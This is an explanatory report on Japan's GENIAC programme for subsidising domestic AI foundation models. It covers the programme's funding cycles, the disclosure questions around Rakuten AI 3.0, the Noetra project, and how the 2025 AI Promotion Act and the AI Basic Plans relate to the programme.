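# GENIAC in Japan's national AI policy: domestic models, sovereignty and the 2025 AI Promotion Act

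## What is GENIAC, and how does it support AI developers?

GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge) is a Japanese government programme that pays part of the cost of developing AI models. Most of the money goes to foundation models, large models that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Training one takes a great deal of computing power, which most companies rent from cloud providers. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) sets the policy. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a state research and development agency, runs the calls for proposals and pays the grants.

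METI announced the programme on 2 February 2024 and set out its reasons in *GENIAC to be Launched as a Project for Enhancing Japan's Capability* (2024). Companies were struggling to secure compute, and Japan's ability to develop generative AI might determine how available the technology would be at home and how much innovation it would produce. Suginoo's METI slides, *生成AI開発力強化に向けた取組について* (杉之尾, 2024), put the capacity of ABCI, then Japan's biggest computer for AI, at 0.8 exaflops (0.8 billion billion calculations a second), shared by about 3,000 users. Developers of the world's leading models had apparently used more than ten times as much. METI also funded new machines, with 156.6 billion yen in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2023, but those take time to build. GENIAC could help sooner because it subsidised the rent of existing machines.

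### From METI's budget to a cloud bill

GENIAC's funding comes from METI's post-5G infrastructure R&D project, which began in fiscal 2019 to develop technology for the next stage of mobile networks. METI's *2024年度行政事業レビューシート* (2024), a budget review sheet, gives fiscal 2029 as the project's planned end. Generative AI is not an obvious fit for a telecommunications project, but METI justifies the funding in *「競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」次回公募に関する検討状況について*, a notice to applicants before cycle 3, by describing generative AI as a killer application of the post-5G era. The more likely reason for using the project is that the fund, the grant rules and NEDO's staff were already in place.

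METI pays a subsidy into a fund at NEDO, and NEDO invites proposals. METI's Commerce and Information Policy Bureau screens the proposals first, NEDO screens them again with outside experts, and a NEDO committee makes the final choice. A winning developer rents machines from a cloud company. NEDO covers a set share of the eligible cost, and the developer pays the rest. NEDO's guidelines for cycle 4, *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026), describe this process.

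The same guidelines require applicants to be Japanese companies, universities or similar bodies with a research base in Japan, though foreign partners may join where a project needs them. Grantees keep the intellectual property. In return, they must publish what they can of their development know-how, for instance in a technical blog or a talk. They don't have to release the model, data or code, and only some projects make a usable model public.

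Suginoo gives the cycle 1 budget as 8.45 billion yen for a first call and 1 billion for a second. The slides also show 29 billion yen from the post-5G fund in the fiscal 2023 supplementary budget. This covers both compute subsidies and data pilots and is not split by cycle. NEDO planned about 10 billion yen for cycle 4, with no ceiling per project. The cycle 1 and cycle 4 budgets average about 945 million and 625 million yen per project, respectively. These are planned budgets, and actual grants surely vary a lot.

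### The four cycles

| Cycle | Development period | Projects | Subsidy rate | Eligible costs | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February–August 2024 | 10 | Fixed amount for small firms, 1/2 for large ones | Fees for Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure | Basic skills in model development |
| 2 | October 2024–April 2025 | 20 | 2/3 for small firms, 1/2 for large ones | Compute from any non-academic provider, outsourced data preparation | Models designed for practical use |
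| 3 | August 2025–March 2026 | 23 or 24 | As in cycle 2 | As in cycle 2 | As in cycle 2, with trials alongside users |
| 4 | From July 2026, for six months to a year | 16 | 2/3 for small and mid-sized firms, 1/2 for large ones | As in cycle 2, plus consumables, other outsourcing and some travel for smaller firms | Specialised models, with extra marks for trials alongside users |

The terms of the first three cycles come from Tsuruoka (鶴岡, 2025), *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*, METI slides from October 2025. The count for cycle 3 is what remains after subtracting the first two cycles from the 53 projects that Akimoto (秋元, 2025) gives for all three in *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて*, another METI presentation. METI selected twenty companies in cycle 2, and nineteen of them presented results. METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) lists the sixteen projects of cycle 4.

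Cycle 1 had two calls with different subsidy terms, and its support was more generous than one table row can show. In the first call, which used Google Cloud, the "fixed amount" (*teigaku*) applied to small firms. In NEDO's cycle 4 guidelines, the same term means a 100 per cent subsidy, though the passage concerns joint research with universities. A startup in the first call therefore probably paid little or nothing for its compute. The second call used Azure and, on Suginoo's figures, already had the two-thirds and one-half rates that became standard.

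For example, under the rates of cycles 2 and 3, a startup with a compute bill of 900 million yen before consumption tax would receive 600 million yen from NEDO and pay 300 million itself. A large firm with the same bill would receive 450 million and pay the other half. The startup would still have to find 300 million yen for about six months of work. Because NEDO checks that applicants can finance their own share, a very young company without investors would have trouble qualifying.

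The developer's freedom to choose machines grew over time. In the Azure call METI reserved the capacity itself, in nodes of eight Nvidia H100 chips. METI's *計算リソースについて*, the compute note for that call, limited each firm to 60 nodes and required the same number throughout, and the charge ran for the whole period whether or not the machines were busy. The standard ceiling on eligible cost was the price per node times the number of nodes. For a firm that rented more than METI's allotment there was a second ceiling, which applied if it came out lower:

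$$Y = X \times \frac{m \times t}{M \times T}$$

*X* is the firm's actual contract price, *M* and *T* are the number of nodes and the length of the period in that contract, and *m* and *t* are the number of nodes and the length of the period that METI provided. If a firm contracted for 120 nodes and METI provided 60 for the same period, the firm could count at most half its bill, and NEDO then applied the subsidy rate to that amount.

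In cycle 2, every applicant had to arrange its own computing provider. According to METI's *計算リソースについて* (2024), an applicant could also request up to 100 nodes that METI had bulk-ordered from Amazon Web Services. From cycle 3 there was no bulk order, and developers now deal with providers directly. They cannot use GENIAC money to rent a university's or national laboratory's supercomputer. Because cloud prices may be tied to the dollar, applicants can budget for exchange-rate changes if they state the rate they assume.

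GENIAC's definition of a foundation model includes adapted models as well as those trained from scratch. For cycle 4, METI's *計算リソースについて* accepts training from scratch, further pretraining (more training on a large body of data) of existing models from any country, and lighter fine-tuning if the starting model is Japanese. Asilla, a security-camera company in cycle 4, chose further pretraining. NEDO's *独自映像データを活用した防犯ドメイン特化VLM基盤モデルの研究開発* describes its plan to train two models from the Qwen3.5 family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on more than eight million records of abnormal incidents.

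### From language models to factories and robots

METI treated cycle 1 largely as practice. Tsuruoka describes it as building the country's basic strength in large language models (models that work with text), with an emphasis on publishing know-how, and counts more than 300 people who gained development experience. METI's *GENIAC to Further Support Generative AI Development in Japan* (2025) gives examples of that experience from a progress meeting in January 2025. Future Corporation found its Japanese text and program code so noisy that training on them lowered benchmark scores, and had to clean the data by hand and with rules. ABEJA, a Tokyo startup building on an earlier Qwen model, could not stop its model from occasionally answering in Chinese. Engineers mostly learn to handle such problems by running into them, which takes expensive machine time.

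By then the programme had already turned towards specialised models. Cycle 2 included models for self-driving cars, drug discovery, animation and tourism. At the start of cycle 3, METI's Takuya Watanabe said the focus would be on real-world use, according to METI's *GENIAC 3rd Cohort Kicks Off, Advancing Japan's Generative AI Ecosystem* (2025). ABEJA made a similar shift, from building Japanese language models in the first two cycles to software agents for essential business tasks in cycle 3. In cycle 4 it is developing an agent that uses the knowledge of experienced mechanics to find the cause of a car's fault and propose a repair.

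METI's July presentation *経済産業省のAI政策のご紹介* (2026) lists only one of the sixteen cycle 4 projects under "language", Sakana AI's plan to adapt open models to Japanese institutions and customs at low cost. The others cover medicine, finance, construction, manufacturing and other fields. Direava wants to use video of an operation to predict bleeding or organ damage a few seconds before it happens. Mercari, an online marketplace, is training a search model on more than four billion transaction records.

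Models like these need data that is not on the internet. METI argues in the same presentation that developers are running out of web text, and that data from workplaces makes up 60 per cent of all data in circulation. Much of it is in formats that a model cannot use. On 14 May 2026 METI and NEDO selected nine projects to make such data "AI-Ready" and two on foundation models for robots, as *METI and NEDO back AI-Ready data and robotics models under GENIAC* (2026) reported. Stockmark, for example, is developing an agent that interviews experienced staff about what they know but have never written down. Fairy Devices is working on a way to break a factory worker's inspection round into labelled steps.

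A related strand funds datasets. By 2025 METI was backing six "data spaces", in which companies pool data under agreed terms and the providers get a fair share of the returns. SoftBank was collecting call-centre speech, and Safie was collecting footage from shops and building sites. The projects selected by July 2026 focus much more on physical work. Three competing robot makers, Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Yaskawa and Fanuc, are jointly recording about 5,000 hours of touch, vision and movement data from manual tasks in factories. Another project will place robots in 35 real homes.

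Robots became a full branch of GENIAC in the second half of 2026. METI's programme website dates the work on autonomous driving from June and the work on general-purpose robots from October, and lists sixteen organisations across the two. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary known for its Japanese language models, announced its selection on 9 September. *製造現場を自動化するロボット向けのVLA基盤モデルおよび遠隔支援システムの開発が、経済産業省とNEDOが推進する国家プロジェクトGENIACに採択* (2026) describes a model for two-armed factory robots that the company will train on about 10,000 hours of manufacturing data. A separate model will predict when a task is about to fail, so that a person can step in remotely. The company expects this to cost less than collecting examples of every rare situation in advance. The approach is sensible if failures are predictable enough, which the project has yet to establish.

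### Events and prizes

To help developers of subsidised models find customers, METI runs a community of developers, user companies, cloud providers and investors, with a Slack workspace, seminars by outside experts, and events that match developers with potential users. Companies without a grant can join after screening. The programme held information sessions for user companies and for venture capital funds in September 2026.

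GENIAC-PRIZE pays for finished applications instead of compute. Entrants build and test an application on a set theme, and judges award money based on the results. The first contest offered about 800 million yen. Its themes were patent-style examination work in government, AI safety, and agents that use Japanese foundation models or similar tools for manufacturing know-how or customer support. Top prizes ranged from 50 million to 100 million yen, according to NEDO (2026). METI wanted the user company to lead entries on the agent theme. The air-conditioner maker Daikin and Fairy Devices won in manufacturing with a joint entry, an agent that supports workers in place of an experienced colleague. The 2026 contest offers 600 million yen for easing labour shortages in essential services. A smaller contest for students building open models for robots and other machines offers about 30 million yen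 in cash, plus compute and other support worth about 400 million yen.

### What METI counts as success

METI's main measures of success are the number of people trained and how well the models score. Akimoto cites a cycle 1 model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that was trained from scratch and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese. That was a good result for a six-month project, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and stopped being the standard to beat long ago. NEDO made a stronger claim in its 2025 call for prize entries, describing some GENIAC models as equal to the best in the world.

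These claims are hard to check from the progress reports. Woven by Toyota did report a clear result at the January 2025 meeting, scoring 85.41 per cent on Kinetics-400, a public test of recognising actions in video, against a target of 80. But Ricoh and AI inside measured their progress on tests they built themselves, which may well suit their customers but don't let outsiders compare the results with those of other models. The selection criteria for cycle 4 put more weight on use. Reviewers score whether a firm will try its model with a real user, what effect it expects, and how large a market it could win.

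The closest thing to an outside assessment of GENIAC is METI's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業（AI 基盤モデル及び先端半導体関連技術開発事業） 中間評価報告書* (2026), a mid-term evaluation from June. A working group of METI's Industrial Structure Council, chaired by the emeritus professor Jun Suzuki, reviewed the goals, progress and management of the post-5G project's work on AI models and advanced semiconductors. Suzuki comes from outside the ministry, but the council advises METI, and the review covers far more than GENIAC. NEDO's *公募説明会* (2026) says the agency has also allocated up to 2.9 billion yen for a commissioned study of how Japan should develop foundation models and how to maximise GENIAC's results. The contractor for that study is badly placed to judge the policy because it is helping to run it.

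No independent study appears to have tested how much of this work the companies would have done without the subsidy, which is the most important question for a subsidy. Researchers should be able to find out, because every cycle 4 applicant agrees that METI may share its data with universities and other researchers to measure the policy's effects, and the firms that NEDO turned down would make a natural comparison group.

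## Why does Japan fund its own models, and does GENIAC reduce dependence?

Japanese companies can already rent or download strong foreign models, so METI has to explain why the state should help pay for domestic ones. The government cites several goals, and a Japanese model helps with some much more than others.

### What the government hopes to gain

Officials often start with the digital deficit, the amount by which Japan's payments abroad for digital services, such as cloud computing, software and online advertising, exceed its earnings from them. It reached 6.7 trillion yen in 2024. In its summary of Noetra, a national model project that began in 2026, the agency NEDO warns that the deficit could widen while Japan's specialised models depend on foreign ones. That is plausible, but the total is a poor measure of how much a model subsidy could save. Much of the deficit is unrelated to AI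 models, and a Japanese company adds to it by training a model on an American cloud.

NEDO also worries about continuity of supply. A company that uses a model through a provider's online service can lose it if the provider raises its prices, retires the model or has to obey its own government. In the basic plan for the same project, NEDO notes that foreign governments may apply their trade controls beyond their borders, and that this could decide whether a market for general-purpose models exists. The agency adds that if Japan builds on foreign models, the developers' business plans and their countries' energy supplies will influence how much power Japanese AI consumes, which matters because Japan produces little of its own energy.

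For manufacturing, the most important reason is data. NEDO expects physical AI (AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines) to absorb large amounts of data from Japanese factories, and it wants a domestic model that companies can train on that data without giving it away. The risk is real, but it comes mainly from sending data to someone else's service. A foreign model running on a company's own servers keeps the data in-house just as well as a Japanese one.

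The government also wants models that fit Japanese language and practice. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) promises to develop and evaluate AI "based on Japan's culture and customs" and to expand the supply of good Japanese text. Leading foreign models already write fluent Japanese, so the gap worth filling is probably in their knowledge of local administration, professional rules and the unwritten habits of particular workplaces.

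Finally, the plan calls for more negotiating power. A buyer with a usable alternative can get better terms without switching to it, so a Japanese model could be worth having even if it were somewhat worse than foreign ones. But if it were too far behind, the foreign supplier would know that the buyer couldn't switch.

### From "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty"

These reasons fall under two concepts from Japan's economic-security policy. Strategic autonomy means avoiding excessive dependence on any one country or company, so that Japan can keep operating if a supplier fails or refuses to serve it. Strategic indispensability means holding a position in the supply chain that other countries need, which gives them a reason not to put pressure on Japan.

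The second plan combines the two in what it calls open "AI Sovereignty". It is open in that the government intends to divide roles with like-minded countries, make systems work together, and manage several models at once. The government also wants an ecosystem that includes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On this view, a ministry that can switch among three foreign models and a Japanese one is better placed than one that can use only a single Japanese product. The plan singles out government, defence and critical infrastructure as areas where Japan needs more autonomy. The goal is reasonable, but the plan sets no threshold for excessive dependence, so it would be rather hard to show that Japan had missed it.

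The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had already argued for this change of emphasis in its *AI White Paper 2.0* (April 2026), which proposed moving from "Sovereign AI" to "AI Sovereignty" and preferred strategic autonomy to "Made-in-Japan Fundamentalism". The party argued that no single nation dominates every layer of AI, and that Japan should build on its strengths in chipmaking equipment, silicon wafers and materials. It still wants domestic products in some areas, such as self-driving AI. These systems improve as cars collect more data, so the party fears that foreign ones will keep pulling further ahead and leave Japanese carmakers tied to a few suppliers.

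The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 is part of the same policy, but its subsidies are separate from GENIAC's. The Act allows ministries to subsidise companies that secure the supply of designated goods, including semiconductors, batteries and cloud services. It also supports research on advanced technologies that matter for security. METI has used the cloud subsidies to help Japanese providers such as Sakura Internet buy processors for AI. GENIAC's grants come from the post-5G fund and go to the developers who rent machines. Both subsidies can support the same project when a GENIAC developer rents machines that a provider bought with help under the Act.

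### Which layers does GENIAC change?

GENIAC does almost nothing to reduce Japan's dependence on foreign chips, because Nvidia still supplies most of the hardware used to train large models. Japan's influence in the chip supply chain comes from being an indispensable supplier of the equipment and materials that chipmakers buy, which is not a result of GENIAC.

Dependence on foreign suppliers is changing more in cloud services, now that developers choose their own providers. Sakana AI is running its cycle 4 project on Sakura Internet's domestic cloud, so a Japanese company operates the machines under Japanese law. The rent stays in Japan, though some of it will leave when Sakura buys more processors from Nvidia. Sakana is adapting open models, as Asilla and ABEJA did with Qwen, so it can control where the model runs and how it behaves without building the base model itself.

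METI's slides from April 2026 openly show overseas language models as the base for the specialised Japanese models whose computing costs GENIAC subsidises. Developers outside GENIAC work in much the same way. Hsiao (2026), in *Japan's enterprises and startups adopt Nvidia open models for specialized AI*, reported that companies and research institutes are adapting Nvidia's open Nemotron models to Japanese industries and public services. Nvidia can thus supply both the chips and the base model for a product that buyers regard as Japanese.

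GENIAC makes the most difference in data and applications. Foreign developers cannot easily obtain records of how a Japanese mechanic finds a fault or how a factory worker handles a part, and GENIAC pays companies to turn such knowledge into training data. METI also plans to collect data on friction and touch with GENIAC's help for use in the Noetra project, according to the GENIAC website (2026). But the Liberal Democratic Party warns that even here, a few foreign firms control much of the software that combines a company's data for AI, and it wants Japan to develop alternatives.

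### Rakuten AI 3.0

The most disputed GENIAC model comes from Rakuten, an online retailer and mobile operator. Rakuten (2026) released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March, described it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model, and said GENIAC paid part of the training cost. Anyone can download it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Rakuten credited "the best from the open source community" but did not name a base model.

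Rakuten's model has 671 billion parameters, according to its model card, and uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). It can handle about 128,000 tokens at once. All three figures match those of DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that users had found "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file, which tells software how to load the model. The technical page for a compressed version, *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, also lists the DeepSeek-V3 architecture.

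Rakuten's model therefore almost certainly uses DeepSeek's architecture. Rakuten could have copied the published design and trained it from scratch, but it is much more likely to have trained DeepSeek's existing weights further, because the schedule was short and Rakuten credited the open-source community. METI and NEDO chose the project in July 2025, and Rakuten (2025) unveiled the model that December.

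KOCPC, a technology blog, reported that Rakuten first published the model without DeepSeek's licence text, then added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright after complaints. That would settle the question of the model's origin, but no established outlet appears to have confirmed it. Neither Rakuten nor METI appears to have explained the choice publicly.

ABEJA had already used a Chinese base model under GENIAC, so the better complaint is about disclosure. A hospital or ministry choosing a "Japanese" model may care a great deal about who originally trained it, and should not have to check a configuration file to find out.

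Rakuten can keep operating its current model without DeepSeek, because nobody can withdraw weights that Rakuten already holds. It can also change the model, run it on Japanese machines and keep customers' data away from DeepSeek. The current model therefore fits the second plan's definition of sovereignty as being able to choose AI and keep operating it. However, Rakuten probably left the most expensive part of the work to DeepSeek, and it will need another foreign release when this model falls behind. It remains dependent for that next model because it has no say in whether DeepSeek will publish its future models.

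### Noetra and the missing base model

METI wants Noetra to fill this gap. SoftBank and other companies founded Noetra to build a multimodal foundation model (one that handles text, images, sound and video) as a base for Japanese robots and other physical AI. Japan Industry News counts 44 investors, mostly manufacturers. On 30 June, METI confirmed 387.3 billion yen for fiscal 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. The total could reach 1 trillion yen over five years, with later payments tied to progress, according to Chen (2026) in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*.

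Noetra's project is not formally part of GENIAC. METI's April slides put the two on separate budget lines, and NEDO's basic plan describes GENIAC as earlier work under the post-5G project. NEDO's selection notice for Noetra doesn't use the GENIAC name, whereas its later list of robot projects, *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC）実施予定先一覧*, has both that name and the post-5G heading. But Noetra's project and GENIAC share people and aims. METI says it built the new project, also known as FRONTia, on what it learned from GENIAC, and that the two will collaborate.

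| | GENIAC cycle 4 | Noetra project |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | About 10 billion yen | 387.3 billion yen in fiscal 2026 |
| How NEDO pays | Subsidy for a share of the developer's costs | Research contract |
| Product | 16 mostly specialised models | General-purpose multimodal models |
| Intellectual property | Developers keep it | NEDO holds it for the main models |
| Release | Know-how where possible, model optional | Trained weights for users in Japan |

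Noetra's first-year budget is nearly 40 times that of cycle 4. NEDO says it is paying through a contract because the initial investment is too large for a private Japanese company to make alone. NEDO keeps the intellectual property in the main models so that no single firm can monopolise them. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research institute, leads a parallel research track under ordinary rules that let researchers keep their inventions.

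The trillion yen is not guaranteed. In its call for proposals, NEDO capped bids for fiscal 2026 at 383.4 billion yen and asked applicants to propose a five-year total. The first contract runs only to March 2028. Outside experts will review the work every year, after which NEDO may change the budget or stop the project. This flexibility is sensible in a field that moves so quickly, though stopping a project with 44 investors and a national mission would be politically difficult.

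By March 2029, Noetra's model should be able to reason about text, images, video and sound, and produce artificial training data for other models. By March 2031 it should also handle physical properties. METI expects Noetra to release at least one model a year along the way. It also wants 80 per cent of Japanese firms working on physical AI to use the project's models by fiscal 2030. This target is easier than it sounds, because METI counts only firms that already receive a certain amount of state support, and training on data from Noetra's model counts as use.

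Noetra would reduce dependence on foreign base models, but not on foreign chips. Japan Industry News reports that Noetra plans a computing facility with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. Construction should start in April 2027 and operations by June 2028, which leaves nine months before the 2029 deadline. Noetra also plans to use machines run by Japan-based providers.

### The government as a customer

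Japanese models need users as well as training budgets, and the government is one of the few buyers with a reason to prefer them. Its GENAI platform gives about 180,000 government employees access to generative AI. The Digital Agency, which runs the platform, is trying out Japanese models alongside foreign ones. In the second plan, the Cabinet Office calls for "active use" of Japanese models and for freedom to choose without relying too heavily on one supplier. It also wants to make GENAI open source so that local governments can adopt it.

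This could help GENIAC's developers, who often have a working model before they have a customer. But a trial mainly provides feedback. Developers need departments to keep paying afterwards, and the plan doesn't reserve a place for models with GENIAC support. The agency will also have to decide what counts as Japanese, including whether a model like Rakuten AI 3.0 should qualify if its original training took place in China.

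Cyber defence, by contrast, gives the government a reason to use foreign AI. The plan calls for "highly capable frontier AI" to find weaknesses in important government systems, and for cooperation with AI developers and foreign agencies. These passages do not name a supplier, but in practice the tools will mostly be foreign. Tasuku Kashiwamura, a researcher at Daiichi Life Research Institute quoted in Japan Today's *Most high-performance AI models have been developed*, says that Japan relies almost entirely on foreign products for the high-performance AI at the centre of cyber defence. Kashiwamura recommends several measures to prepare for the risks, including the use of widely available open-source models.

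Using foreign models here is consistent with open sovereignty, since a government that refused the best tools would leave its systems easier to attack. But it keeps Japan dependent in one of the areas where losing access would hurt most, and GENIAC models for construction or car repair can't replace the foreign ones.

### Is a domestic model worth the subsidy?

GENIAC appears to have attracted little sustained criticism, but there is a serious case against subsidising domestic models. Foreign companies give away good open models and replace them often, so a Japanese model may be out of date by the time it is ready. METI's first goal for Noetra is to match the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies commonly use. Achieving that goal alone would mean spending a very large sum on something companies can already download. The money might achieve more by helping companies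 use AI. The government admits in the second plan that Japan's gap with other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025.

Supporters can reply that foreign companies could stop publishing free models. If they did, Japan could not quickly assemble an experienced team and a supply of training data. No single company has much reason to pay to keep these ready, because the whole economy would share the benefit. Engineers who have trained large models are also better at judging and adapting foreign ones, so the spending has some value even if foreign models remain available.

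The disagreement depends on how likely foreign suppliers are to close their models and how quickly Japan could replace them. GENIAC is easier to defend than Noetra on both counts. It costs relatively little, and much of what it pays for, such as experienced engineers and data from Japanese workplaces, will remain useful whichever base model comes next. Noetra is a much larger bet, and it depends on American processors that have yet to arrive. If the United States tightened its export controls, Noetra could lose the machines it needs for training, while a company that had already downloaded an open model could keep using it.

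## Who directs Japan's AI policy, and what did the 2025 Act change for GENIAC?

METI decides how GENIAC works, but the programme is part of an AI policy shared by more than a dozen ministries and agencies. From 2023, the AI Strategy Council, a group of outside experts, was the government's main adviser on that policy. The 2025 AI Promotion Act made a new body under the Cabinet responsible for coordinating the ministries.

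### The AI Strategy Council

The Council first met at the Prime Minister's office on 11 May 2023, according to the Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. Three of the other seven members were academics and one was a lawyer. The remaining three ran companies: Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's research arm, Yohei Sadoshima of the creative agency Cork, and Kunihiro Tanaka of the cloud provider Sakura Internet.

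Two weeks later the members finished a provisional summary of issues, *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023). They argued that compute and data were the most important things the government could provide. Japan had far less compute than its developers needed, and other countries were competing for the same processors. The members expected electricity to be the next big shortage. They also wanted national research institutes to take the lead in preparing Japanese-language data.

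They argued for domestic development partly because of the digital deficit. Their stronger argument was that a country that takes no part in developing AI loses touch with the latest technical knowledge and finds it harder to understand the risks. This argument fits GENIAC's emphasis on training engineers.

The members doubted that ordinary government research programmes could keep up with generative AI. They recommended fast, flexible support that respected the market, helped developers catch up with the frontier and trained skilled people. METI launched GENIAC just over eight months later, and the programme has most of these features.

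*AI戦略の課題と対応*, a Council paper from May 2024, comes close to linking the 2023 summary to GENIAC. Its review of the Council's first year puts the summary on the same page as the domestic measures that followed, including support for startups that develop models, and an annex describes that support under GENIAC's name. This is good evidence that the Council regarded GENIAC as part of the national strategy. It doesn't show that METI created the programme because of the Council's advice, since METI had its own reasons to worry about compute.

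### From an expert council to the Cabinet

In the same paper, the Council relied on companies' voluntary efforts under government guidelines, but wanted to study whether Japan needed new rules. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act a year later, on 28 May 2025. The Act's principles and basic measures took effect on 4 June. The rest of the Act, which covers the national plan and the new coordinating body, took effect on 1 September.

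The AI Strategic Headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, promotes its implementation and coordinates the ministries' work. The Prime Minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and every other minister is a member. Articles 19 to 25 set out its membership and powers. Japanese Law Translation publishes the law in English as *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025).

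The Headquarters can ask ministries, local governments and state agencies for documents, opinions and explanations. In cases of particular need, it can also ask private companies. NEDO is a state agency, so the Headquarters could ask it how well a GENIAC cycle went. But these articles don't let the Headquarters choose grantees or move money between ministries' programmes. Its influence comes mainly from its membership, because a METI minister who disregarded the plan would be going against a Cabinet decision they had joined.

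The Expert Panel on AI Strategy has taken over the Council's advisory role. The Headquarters created the Panel by its own decision on 12 September 2025; the Act does not provide for it. All eight of the Council's original members appear in the attendance lists for the Panel's meetings in April or June 2026, and Matsuo still chairs it. The newcomers include the head of the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI) and executives from NEC, Sakana AI and ABEJA.

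Politicians decide what the plan should cover, and the Panel advises on the plan and its revisions. On 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for investment targets, regulatory reform, training and a data strategy by summer 2026, according to a Cabinet Office discussion paper from April 2026. Working groups on these subjects met from February to the end of March.

At least three Panel members run or help to run companies with a commercial interest in GENIAC. GENIAC has supported Sakana AI and ABEJA, and Sakura Internet provides the machines for Sakana's cycle 4 project. In 2024 Sakura also won up to 50.1 billion yen under the separate cloud subsidies, the largest of six awards that spring. These companies know better than most officials what it takes to train a model, and they don't choose GENIAC's grantees. Still, a panel with these members is unlikely to press very hard on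 whether the subsidies are worth the money.

### What the Act offers a model developer

Article 3(2) comes closest to GENIAC's purpose. It sets out a basic principle that Japan should keep the ability to research and develop AI and make its AI industry more competitive, and it describes AI as important for national security. Article 4 makes the government responsible for measures that follow this principle. A policy of buying all of Japan's AI from abroad would be hard to reconcile with the Act. But Article 3(2) does not specify how much ability is enough, and Japan might satisfy it by having engineers who are good at adapting foreign models.

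Article 10 requires the government to take the legislative, financial and other measures needed to carry out its AI policy. This helps METI argue for funding, but the article sets no amount and the Act creates no budget line for GENIAC. METI still has to win the money through the normal budget process.

Article 12 requires the government to expand large computing facilities and datasets and make them widely available to researchers and businesses. This describes ABCI, the state research institute's computer, better than it describes GENIAC's compute subsidy, which pays for machines that one developer rents for its own project. It also fits the Japanese text that the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology prepares for AI developers. By May 2024 that institute had collected about 880 terabytes of raw web data, and its largest cleaned dataset was 2.9 terabytes. GENIAC's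 data projects fit the article better than its compute support does, at least where several companies can use the results.

Article 7 also requires any business that develops AI products or uses AI in its work to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act doesn't define cooperation and contains no fines. GENIAC developers have much more specific obligations under NEDO's grant terms, such as publishing know-how.

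### Is the Act GENIAC's legal basis?

The Act supports GENIAC's aims, but it is not the programme's legal basis. METI launched GENIAC 16 months before the Act began to take effect, and the first two cycles had finished by then. GENIAC's funding still comes through the post-5G fund at NEDO. The programme could continue with the same fund and grant rules if the Diet repealed the Act, and METI could close GENIAC and support developers another way without breaking the Act.

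The AI Basic Plans don't provide a separate legal basis either. Under Article 18, the Headquarters drafts a plan and the Prime Minister asks the Cabinet to adopt it. An adopted plan guides the ministries but doesn't by itself create a grant programme or authorise spending.

GENIAC does not appear in the Cabinet Office's English text of either the first plan, the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), or the second. The "GENAI" in the second plan is a different name, for the platform for government employees. GENIAC is also missing from the Japanese draft of the second plan that went to the Headquarters, so its absence is not a translation error. The plan's last chapter covers follow-up, annual revision and coordination with other national plans, and no list of programmes is annexed.

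The second plan names some subsidies, including one that helps smaller companies adopt AI, but not GENIAC. That omission means little, because the plan doesn't name Noetra either, and Noetra's project is by far the largest item in the AI budget.

### GENIAC's kind of work in the two plans

Several items in the plans describe GENIAC's existing work or work much like it. An item's lead ministry coordinates policy across the government, but that role does not give it control of another ministry's programme.

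| Work | Plan of December 2025 | Plan of July 2026 | Ministries in the July plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Secure compute for AI research and development | Secure it for the use of AI as well | Internal Affairs leads, with METI, Education and Environment |
| Better models | Improve performance and combine text, images and other data | Same | Cabinet Office leads, with METI, Internal Affairs and Education |
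| Base models | Energy-efficient foundation models | Multimodal foundation models for physical AI | METI alone |
| Workplace data | New datasets and a platform for linking data | Adds tools for refining data, and Japanese platform services | METI alone for the additions |
| Sector-specific AI | New business models in industries where Japan is strong | A strategy and concentrated investment for each chosen sector | Cabinet Office leads, with the ministries concerned |
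| Robots | Research, trials and public demand for AI robots | Adds support for robot makers, parts and supply chains | Cabinet Office leads on research, METI alone on robot makers |
| Communities and contests | Support networks and hold problem-solving contests | Adds the aim of training people to put AI into practice | Cabinet Office leads, with METI and Education |

The items on workplace data and contests closely match GENIAC's data projects and GENIAC-PRIZE. The item on base models describes Noetra better than it describes GENIAC. METI is listed in every row except sector-specific AI, but it is the sole ministry only for base models, data tools and robot makers. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has the coordinating role on compute, which is GENIAC's longest-running part.

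The biggest change between the plans is the emphasis on "vertical AI", which combines data, models and applications for one field of work. In 2023 the Council wondered whether one large system would dominate the market or whether separate systems for fields such as medicine and law would succeed. The first plan already noted the growing value of specialised applications, but the second makes them a national priority. It puts even more weight on the ability to use AI throughout society than on the ability to develop models. The ability to use AI includes compute, electricity, skilled people, data and suitable rules.

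Physical AI was prominent in the first plan too. The second explains how the government expects vertical AI to support it. Companies using specialised AI at work would record their staff's experience, including knowledge nobody has written down, and developers would then use that data for AI that controls machines. This is plausible for some jobs, but an account of how a mechanic diagnoses a fault won't teach a robot how hard to turn a bolt. Robots also need data on touch and movement, which is why GENIAC's separate recording projects matter.

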